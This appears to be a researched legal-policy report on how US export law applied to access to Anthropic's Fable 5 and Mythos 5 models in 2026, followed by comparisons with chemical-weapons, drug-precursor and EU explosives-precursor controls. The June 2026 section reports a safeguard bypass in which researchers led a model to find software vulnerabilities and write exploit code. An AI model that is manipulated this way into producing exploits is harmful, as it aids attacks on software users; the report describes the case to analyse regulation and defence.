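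A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Commerce accepted that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS formally removed 4E091 only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, adds that BIS also deleted the definition of model weights and a provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad. The classification lasted 22 months, but probably nobody had to get a licence under it.

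Even if officials had enforced 4E091, it would not have covered people who use a model through a website. Rozenshtein points out that the weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. Under the EAR's deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

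### The June 2026 letters

In June 2026, Commerce tried to control access to AI models directly. On 9 June, the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software against attack. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

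On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about two of its models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could receive either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

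The two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official also blamed the company's response (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor, already known flaws.

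Anthropic later gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. These results support Anthropic's view of the Amazon report, but they don't show what abilities a broader bypass might have unlocked. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards. Testers had found no bypass that unlocked all of those abilities.

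Anthropic's executives spent the next two weeks negotiating with Lutnick and other officials. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had met their security concerns. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense because Anthropic knew exactly who was using Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

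By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release;
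- to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Some of this was a continuation of testing arrangements nearly two years old. HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to help it comply.

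### Is access a "release"?

The order of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect at once and require no public consultation. BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two legal bases. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

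The section on military intelligence fits the order badly. A risk from Russian spies does not seem to justify cutting off a Canadian accountant, and Commerce did not explain which intelligence uses it feared. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis.

The power over emerging technologies is broader, but Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic was exporting something. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. In his letter, Lutnick did not identify an item that Fable 5 was required to develop, produce or use. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

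For foreigners inside the United States, the argument depends on what counts as a "release". A user sends a prompt and gets back text, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model. It relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to technology is not a release. For users abroad, Commerce could argue that Anthropic was sending the model out of the country, but the answers users receive don't contain the weights.

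BIS's advice to companies also counts against Commerce. In 2009 it advised that supplying computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took a similar view of software, so a company could host a program on an American server for foreigners to use as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS still had its cloud opinions on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

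Commerce's best technical argument is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted its models' abilities this way, so it can hardly argue that users take nothing of the model with them. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

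This answer is good but incomplete. A distilled copy lacks the original weights but may have much of what made them valuable. The exclusion also helps only with people inside the United States, since sending object code abroad can still be an export. But distillation takes a very large number of queries, so the risk of it would justify limits on query volume, or action against suspected copiers, much more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

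In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to control remote access to items covered by the EAR. The bill was still pending when the June controls ended. It suggests that BIS did not already have this power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

The government's position is stronger than this list of objections suggests. BIS's advisory opinions on cloud services aren't statutes, and an agency can change its position if it gives reasons. BIS wrote those opinions years before anyone could rent a frontier model, and a foreign intelligence service may want only such a model's answers. Congress gave Commerce power over emerging technologies because nobody can list them in advance. And if Fable 5's safeguards had really failed, waiting for an ordinary rule would have left the model open to attackers for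 months.

Rozenshtein criticises the letter but finds its legal framework plausible on its face. He thinks Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do that.

Anthropic also had a possible defence in the EAR's exclusion for software that its owner has widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this defence plausible, but Anthropic would have had trouble winning with both it and the argument that using a model is not the same as receiving it. If users do not receive the model, letting millions of them use it does not amount to publishing it.

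The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury uses for sanctions, would not have given Commerce a more secure legal basis. The act clearly covers services as well as goods, since the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress barred the President from using it to control "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably belong in that category.

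A court might have settled some of this in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion is an American legal-technology company with developers in Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had needed to build and run its platform, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. The government can't always end a lawsuit by stopping conduct it could resume, but Legion had its access back and much less to ask the court for. Anthropic never sued, so Commerce's theory remains untested in court.

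### Can an answer be controlled technology?

Treating the model's answer as the export avoids the problem over "release", because the user clearly receives the answer. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers some answers. A detailed design for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chatbot's answer as in a leaked document. The EAR's definition of technology depends on what the information is for, regardless of whether an engineer or a model produced it. The same is true of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military items, which once covered encryption.

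The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert on ITAR classification. The institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the tests don't show whether the information would work in practice.

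The foreign user is the recipient, so someone else must be the exporter. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" sending the item abroad. A Just Security article concludes that this is the company that developed the model and gives the user access, since it chooses the safeguards and decides who may have an account. The article does not cover open-weight models.

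Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, so a developer might reply that its model learned from public material. This will often be a good defence, since a model that repeats a textbook on radar adds nothing to what is public. But a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that no one has published. Nor is the model's answer "published", because it goes to one person rather than to the public.

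Civil liability under the export rules is strict, so an exporter can owe a penalty without knowledge or intent. A developer is not automatically excused because a user tricked its model. An AI company could in principle be liable for a single answer that no employee ever saw, whereas under copyright law Cox escaped contributory liability even though it knew that subscribers were infringing.

It is close to impossible for a developer to comply with a rule that applies export controls to a model's answers. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, but a model answers in seconds. The decision also depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. In Just Security's example, information that a Canadian in Canada may receive freely could require a licence for a South African in the United States, and the law might forbid sending it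 to a Russian in Russia. A developer could refuse every question near a controlled subject, but those subjects include much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing, and customers could turn to Chinese models.

Just Security therefore recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, expect more of developers when the danger is greater, and consider what foreign models already provide. The problem is easier to manage inside an AI company. Universities and defence contractors already use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits and logs. A developer could use similar plans for foreign employees who work with unreleased models.

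The EAR's definitions support the argument that a model's answers can be controlled exports better than they support the claim that access is a release. But that argument doesn't justify the June order, because Lutnick required a licence for two named models and did not say which answers were controlled. Also, until someone asks a question, there is no answer to export, only potential access, which BIS had said was not a release.

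### Renting advanced chips

In November 2026 BIS restricted remote use of chips, but not of AI models. American rules had limited sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in a third country. BIS (2026) said it aimed to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments.

The interim final rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster explains that a supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The companies are those with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

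"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer over several sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if someone later puts them to this use. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

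BIS avoided the dispute over "release" by attaching the licence to the chip. A chip is a physical object that the EAR plainly cover, and BIS has long restricted goods according to their end use. It did not have to argue that renting out computing power is itself an export. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without abandoning it.

Renting computing power also gives a customer more control than getting answers from a hosted model. A company that rents a thousand chips can train or run its own model on them, with whatever safeguards it likes or none. Someone who puts questions to a hosted model doesn't control the chips, and the developer can refuse a request or close the account. A threshold based on the amount of processing wouldn't identify dangerous answers, since a dangerous answer may take no more computation than a harmless one. The distinction between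 renting chips and getting answers may be less clear for very large customers, because running a model for them also takes many chips, and a data centre that did this for a Chinese company might come within the rule's wording.

BIS deleted 4E091 in the same document. The Commerce Control List still has entries for the chips that developers use to train frontier models, but it no longer has one for the models' weights.

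### Speed, nationality and the missing standard

The main advantage of the June letter was speed. Commerce cut off worldwide access to two models in an evening, whereas Mexico's suit against the gun manufacturers lasted four years. If a model were about to help someone do great harm, a court judgment years later would come too late to prevent it.

But nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, an American criminal could have kept Fable 5 while the people defending a British hospital's network lost it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The partial exemption of 26 June was better targeted because it depended on which organisations would use Mythos 5, and it covered their foreign employees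 too.

Commerce also published no standard for how dangerous a model or a bypass must be before it would act. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that treating every developer this way would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. Commerce never said whether a narrow bypass was enough, so other developers could not tell what would get them a similar letter.

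Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in an existing EAR holding category for new technologies. Developers would then at least know when they needed a licence.

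After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each bypass would be scored on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would have scored low on at least the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. The scale is only a proposal, and some of the companies drafting it make models that it would be used to assess.

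## How does the law control chemicals that have ordinary uses?

The June order on Anthropic's models was not based on a published standard. Chemical law depends heavily on published standards because thousands of companies trade in chemicals, and most need a rule that a sales clerk can follow. A list of dangerous chemicals always leaves gaps, so legislators often add a broader rule about what the holder or buyer intends to do with a chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention, US law on drug precursors and the European Union's rules on explosives precursors all use lists, but they differ in how much they rely on purpose.

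### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Bombs and shells full of poison are only a small part of what it prohibits, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* Under Article II of the Convention, a toxic chemical or its precursor can be a weapon on its own. The Convention defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, which includes many of the products in a hardware shop.

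The general purpose criterion excludes chemicals that people hold for permitted purposes. Article II permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine, as well as protection against chemical weapons. It also permits military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, so an army may keep poisonous rocket fuel. Law enforcement, including riot control, is permitted too. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, although the Convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

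A chemical must be held for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A government may need a little nerve agent to test gas masks, but that would not explain a stock of a hundred tonnes. Inspectors can therefore check what a government holds even when they cannot tell what it intends. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Direct Sales*, where it treated the number of morphine tablets sold as part of the evidence of what the wholesaler knew.

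The criterion covers even chlorine, which water companies use to disinfect drinking water and manufacturers use to make plastics. Chlorine is on none of the Convention's three schedules, so a factory can produce thousands of tonnes without declaring them under the Convention. But it becomes a chemical weapon if someone holds it in order to poison people. In January 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

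The criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the schedules did not include that family of chemicals, but the agent was already a prohibited weapon. Member states added Novichok agents in November 2019, the first change to the schedules.

The United States applied the Convention's prohibitions to private people by writing the criterion into a criminal statute. Prosecutors used the statute against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover this kind of local assault. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that under the government's reading, a parent who considered killing the family goldfish with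 vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. A test based on purpose applies to vinegar as well as nerve agents, so prosecutors or judges have to exclude the trivial cases.

### What are the schedules for?

The schedules, not the general purpose criterion, determine which chemical plants inspectors visit. Under Article II, the schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", and leaving a chemical off them does not make it lawful to use as a weapon.

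Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make in large amounts, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

The routine duties are lighter for chemicals with more lawful uses. A country may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A government has to declare a plant that makes phosgene only if the plant produces more than 30 tonnes a year, and the site becomes open to routine inspection above 200 tonnes. The ban on chemical weapons, however, applies to any amount. If the owner of a plant that makes 25 tonnes a year sets aside one cylinder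 for a poisoner, that cylinder is a chemical weapon, even though nobody has to declare the plant.

Article II also contains a test that resembles the staple-article doctrine. It helps define the chemical weapons production facilities that the Convention requires governments to close and then destroy or convert. A plant can qualify if it makes a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and "has no use, above 1 tonne per year" for permitted purposes. Plants that can produce less than a tonne a year are exempt. The Convention's drafters specified how much lawful use is enough, which the Supreme Court did not do in *Sony*.

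### Drug precursors in the United States

US drug law divides chemicals used to make illegal drugs into two lists. List I contains chemicals that are important to making a drug, including pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant that criminals turn into methamphetamine. List II contains other chemicals used in the process, such as acetone, which also removes nail varnish. Companies that make or distribute List I chemicals must generally register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). If the DEA revokes a company's registration, the U.S. Code makes it a crime for the company to knowingly keep List I chemicals it obtained under that registration.

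The U.S. Code's *Regulation of listed chemicals and certain machines* requires the seller to identify the buyer in each regulated transaction and to keep a record of the date, the parties, the quantity and the method of transfer for two years. The Attorney General sets a threshold amount for many chemicals and can count several sales to one customer together. Splitting a purchase to avoid the recordkeeping is a separate crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

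Sellers must also report suspicious orders to the government at the earliest practicable opportunity. These include orders with an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or anything else that the seller believes may point to illegal use. Sellers must report unusual losses too, because reports on orders would not reveal theft.

For most suspicious orders, this section requires the seller to file a report but does not require it to refuse the sale. If the Attorney General has sent the seller a description of a particular person, the seller must report any proposed deal with that person and may not complete it without approval. Even when approval is not required, a seller that reports an order and then fills it takes a serious risk, because the report is evidence that it suspected the buyer. The wholesaler in *Direct Sales* was convicted despite its paperwork.

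Congress extended these controls to the shop counter in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which the President signed on 9 March 2006. Interim rules followed that September, though the agency did not make them final until 2020, as DEA (2020) records. The act covers over-the-counter medicines that contain pseudoephedrine or two similar ingredients, and it limits both sellers and buyers by the weight of the active ingredient:

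| Who | Limit |
|---|---|
| Shop | 3.6 grams a day to any one buyer, however many purchases the buyer makes |
| Mail-order or mobile seller | 7.5 grams to any one customer in 30 days |
| Buyer | 9 grams in 30 days, of which at most 7.5 grams may come by post or courier |

An adult who took the usual maximum dose of pseudoephedrine every day for a month would use about 6 grams, so the limits rarely affect a single patient. A parent buying for a large family could reach them, and a buyer who knowingly exceeds the 30-day limit commits a crime even if everyone in the family has a cold. Prosecutors don't have to show why the buyer wanted the medicine, whereas purpose is the central question under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

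A shop must keep medicine containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The buyer must show photo identification and sign a logbook with a name, address, date and time. Lying in the logbook is a federal crime, and the shop must keep each entry for at least two years. A sale of a single pack with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine needs no logbook entry. The shop must also train its staff and certify to the government that it has done so. Mail-order sellers must confirm the buyer's identity before shipping.

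Because these logbooks could reveal a good deal about people's health, Congress told the Attorney General to forbid any use of them except to enforce the law or recall a product. It also gave shops immunity from civil suits when they hand logbook information to the police in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or commit deliberate misconduct.

The limit on buyers covers a month, but the limit on ordinary shops covers only a day. Someone who buys 3.6 grams at each of three shops on the same afternoon has bought 10.8 grams and committed a crime, but each shop has stayed within its limit. Federal law does not require the shops to pool their logbooks. A duty on individual sellers works poorly when noticing the pattern requires seeing all the sales.

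### "Reasonable cause to believe"

Under the U.S. Code (2020), the most serious offence for suppliers is possessing or distributing a listed chemical "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that it will be used to make an illegal drug. This applies even when sales stay within the retail limits. The maximum sentence is 20 years for a List I chemical and 10 years for a List II chemical.

The Ninth Circuit's *Controlled Substance—Possession or Distribution of Listed Chemical*, a model jury instruction, explains how to apply these words. Jurors first consider what facts the defendant actually knew, then ask whether those facts would lead a reasonable person in the defendant's position to conclude that someone would use the chemical to make a drug. The defendant need not have known that the chemical was on a list.

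This standard is partly subjective. In *United States v. Munguia* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that jurors must consider the defendant's own knowledge and sophistication, not those of a hypothetical person. Suppose a stranger buys a shop's whole stock of cold tablets every Monday. A pharmacist with 20 years of experience may have reasonable cause to believe that the tablets will be used to make methamphetamine, while a new assistant who has never heard of the drug may not.

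In 2005, federal authorities in Georgia charged 49 convenience-store clerks and owners, 44 of them Indian immigrants, after informants had bought goods and hinted at their purpose. One informant said he needed to "finish up a cook". Some clerks said they thought he meant a barbecue. If jurors only had to decide what an ordinary American would have understood, they could convict someone who had missed the hint.

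"Reasonable cause to believe" is therefore harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. A seller is not guilty merely for failing to investigate, or for knowing that some customers make drugs. The facts must point to the particular chemical and misuse. But the standard is easier to prove than actual knowledge, because a seller who knew the damning facts can't defend himself by saying he never drew the obvious conclusion.

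Congress chose different mental states for related offences. Under *21 USC 842*, negligence is enough for failing to keep a record or make a report. Supplying laboratory materials to someone who uses them to make drugs is an offence only if the supplier acts with reckless disregard. If the Attorney General warns a company in writing that a customer has used its supplies to make drugs, and the company sells to that customer again two weeks or more later, the law presumes recklessness, but the company can rebut the presumption. The notices that Cox received about its subscribers had no comparable effect.

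| Wrong | What the supplier must know or intend |
|---|---|
| Failing to keep a required record or make a report | Nothing, since negligence is enough |
| Supplying laboratory materials to someone who makes drugs with them | Reckless disregard of the illegal use |
| Supplying a listed chemical that will become an illegal drug | Knowledge, or reasonable cause to believe it |
| Selling more than the daily retail limit | Knowledge that the sale breaks the limit |
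| Supplying a listed chemical for drugs that others will smuggle into the United States | Knowledge or intent that it will become a drug, and at least reasonable cause to believe that others will smuggle the drug in |
| Contributory copyright infringement after *Cox* | Intent that users infringe |
| Aiding and abetting, as in *Smith & Wesson* | A wish for the crime to succeed, and action to help it |

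The third row is much stricter than the last two. A chemical distributor can go to prison for a sale he did not know was criminal, while an internet provider that knows about infringement can escape contributory liability. One justification is that Congress has picked out the chemicals that criminals want. A distributor of List I chemicals has registered, has to identify its customers and knows that the government is watching for unusual orders, so it is fairer to expect it to recognise a suspicious buyer than to expect this of a grocer selling sugar.

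That justification doesn't explain the whole statute, though. Another section of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to possess any "equipment, chemical, product, or material" with reasonable cause to believe that it will be used to make illegal drugs, whether or not it is on a list. A neighbouring clause applies the same test to distributing them. Even the grocer could in principle be guilty of selling sugar, if drug makers needed it and the evidence about a particular buyer were strong enough. Sellers of ordinary goods are protected mainly because they rarely know enough about any one customer to meet this test.

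### Explosives precursors in Europe

Several ingredients of homemade bombs are common household or garden products. Hydrogen peroxide, for instance, bleaches hair and disinfects surfaces. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) controls such products mainly by concentration. The public may not buy, import, possess or use a chemical on the first of its two lists above a stated concentration. Chemicals on the second list remain on open sale. Suppliers must report suspicious transactions in chemicals on either list, including first-list products below the concentration limit.

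Restricting a chemical by concentration is useful when a weak product does the ordinary job but is much harder to misuse. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* quotes the reasoning behind the EU's concentration limits, that a lower concentration can preserve legitimate uses while making illicit explosives "significantly less likely". A customer who wants to clean a bathroom loses very little, and the shop doesn't have to ask what the bottle is for. This works only if the dangerous and harmless uses need different strengths, which is not true of every chemical.

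The ban applies to "members of the general public", meaning people acting for purposes unconnected with their trade, business or profession. A farmer who can show a need for a product at work can therefore buy it even if a hobbyist can't. To check this, the seller asks for proof of identity, the company's registration details and the intended use. The seller must then judge whether the use fits the business, and should question, for example, a hairdresser who orders a strong fertiliser ingredient. The seller need not repeat the check within a year unless a new order differs significantly from earlier ones, and must keep the information for 18 months.

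Each EU country may also license private individuals to use some of these products, up to a second, higher concentration. Officials consider whether the applicant has a real need, whether a weaker product or a substitute would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and any criminal convictions elsewhere in the EU. They must refuse a licence if they have reasonable grounds to doubt the stated purpose. A licence lasts at most three years. The shop writes each purchase on it, so a licensed buyer, unlike an American buyer of cold medicine, carries a record from one shop to the next.

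Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, and every country must keep a contact point open day and night to receive reports. The regulation lists several warning signs:

- The customer is vague about the intended use or cannot plausibly explain it.
- The quantity, concentration or combination of products is unusual for legitimate use.
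- The customer won't prove their identity or address.
- The customer insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

The duty to report applies when there are "reasonable grounds" for suspecting that the buyer means to make explosives. This is a lower standard than "reasonable cause to believe", which is sensible because meeting it leads to a report to the authorities, not a 20-year sentence. The 24 hours for reporting start only when the seller forms the suspicion. The regulation also requires sellers and marketplaces to have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, so a seller can't use never having thought about it as an excuse.

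A seller may refuse a suspicious order but does not have to if the buyer is otherwise entitled to the product. The seller must report the order whether the purchase was completed or only attempted. If attempts went unreported, a bomb-maker turned away by one shop could try another without the police knowing.

### How much can a list do?

Chemical lists go out of date, and legislators can update them in several ways. Under the EU regulation, the European Commission can change the concentration limits and add chemicals to the reporting list without a full new law (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710*, 2023). But the Parliament and the member states must amend the regulation to ban public sales of a new chemical. This makes it easier to extend the reporting duty, which doesn't burden honest customers, than to take another product off the shelf. The regulation also required the Commission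 to evaluate it by 2 February 2026.

Even a quick update to EU drug law can take months. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA, 2026) reports that the Commission added nine drug precursors to the EU's controls in April 2026, after the agency had assessed them in 2025. The controls did not apply until 18 September. Traffickers can use those months to switch to another chemical. They can also use "designer precursors", which serve the same purpose as a listed chemical but differ enough from it to be legal.

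The European Commission proposed a broader law on drug precursors in December 2025 and assessed its likely effects in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). Two committees of the European Parliament backed the plan in November 2026 by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that the law would ban designer precursors, with safeguards for legitimate research. Suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals would have to register if they dealt in more than a set quantity, and online marketplaces would have to check that sellers were authorised before a listing appeared. The existing explosives rules are less demanding for marketplaces, which must inform sellers of their duties and help them comply.

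The three systems divide the work between lists and broader rules quite differently:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | US drug-precursor law | EU explosives-precursor regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad rule** | Bans any toxic chemical held for a purpose that is not permitted | Bans supply of any material with reasonable cause to believe it will be used to make illegal drugs | None, since national criminal law deals with bomb-making |
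| **List** | Three schedules | Lists I and II | One list for the public ban, another for reports alone |
| **Threshold** | Tonnes a year | Size of the sale, with daily and monthly limits for cold medicine | Concentration |
| **Who has the routine duties** | Governments, which collect the information from plants | Makers, distributors, shops and buyers | Sellers, marketplaces and buyers |

Chemical controls need both a broad rule and routine duties. With only the Convention's ban, inspectors would have to look for harmful intent at every chemical plant in the world. People can evade a list by choosing a chemical that isn't on it, and a threshold by buying just under it, which is why US law punishes buyers who split their orders. The EU regulation has no broad rule, so a seller has no duty under it to report a bomb-maker who buys only unlisted chemicals.

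Penalties for misusing a chemical can also remain in force after duties to secure it lapse, as happened with the US programme for protecting chemical plants. The Department of Homeland Security required sites to report if they held more than set quantities of any of some 300 chemicals, including chlorine. The sites it considered most at risk had to adopt security plans and accept inspections. In July 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority expire, so the department could no longer enforce those duties. Stealing chlorine to poison people was still a serious federal crime, but the programme no longer required the chlorine's owner to guard against the theft.

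## Have controls on chemical precursors worked, and do they have a counterpart in biology?

Controls on chemical precursors have sometimes badly disrupted illegal drug markets, but the markets have usually recovered. There is much less evidence on controls for explosives precursors. Biology has a rough counterpart in the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which governments have mostly encouraged rather than required.

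### What happened when precursors ran short

In mid-1995 the US government shut down large suppliers whose chemicals were going to methamphetamine makers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

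The drug's price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests came close to their old levels within 18 months. Buyers may therefore have paid the usual price for a weaker drug for much of that time, so the price alone probably makes the recovery look faster than it was.

Most controls are less drastic than closing a major supplier. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states passed limits on cold medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine. Because the states acted at different times, *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) compared states that had a law with states that did not yet have one, and estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36%.

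According to the 2013 draft of the study, police had been finding about 14 laboratories a month in an average state, and the laws cut that by about five. Production capacity fell by only about 26%, because the laws mainly affected small laboratories. The price did not rise, and purity may have increased slightly. Drug arrests and positive drug tests at workplaces and in hospitals did not change significantly.

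Police find only some laboratories, so the 36% figure is accurate only if their chance of finding one stayed the same. That chance may have risen a little, because some officers visited people whose names kept appearing in the shops' logbooks, and if it did, the true fall was larger than 36%.

Dobkin and colleagues think users switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, especially Mexico. The Drug Enforcement Administration had estimated that smaller domestic laboratories supplied only 35% of what Americans consumed in 2004. Closing home laboratories still has some benefit, because they produce toxic waste and sometimes catch fire. But the laws inconvenienced people with colds and had no visible effect on drug use.

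Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls and enforcement actions. They classed 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective. The results varied enormously:

| Control | Main effects | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|
| US law on wholesale sales, 1989 | Heroin price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
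| Closure of US suppliers, 1995 | Methamphetamine price tripled, hospital admissions halved | 4 months for price, up to 18 months for the rest |
| State limits on cold medicine, 2004–2006 | 36% fewer laboratories, no change found in consumption | Not applicable to consumption |
| US control of a chemical used to make cocaine, 2006 | Cocaine price doubled, past-year use down 32% | At least 7 years |
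| Closure of a Mexican company, 2007 | Treatment admissions in Mexico down 56%, past-month methamphetamine use in the US down 45% | About a year for admissions, several years for use |

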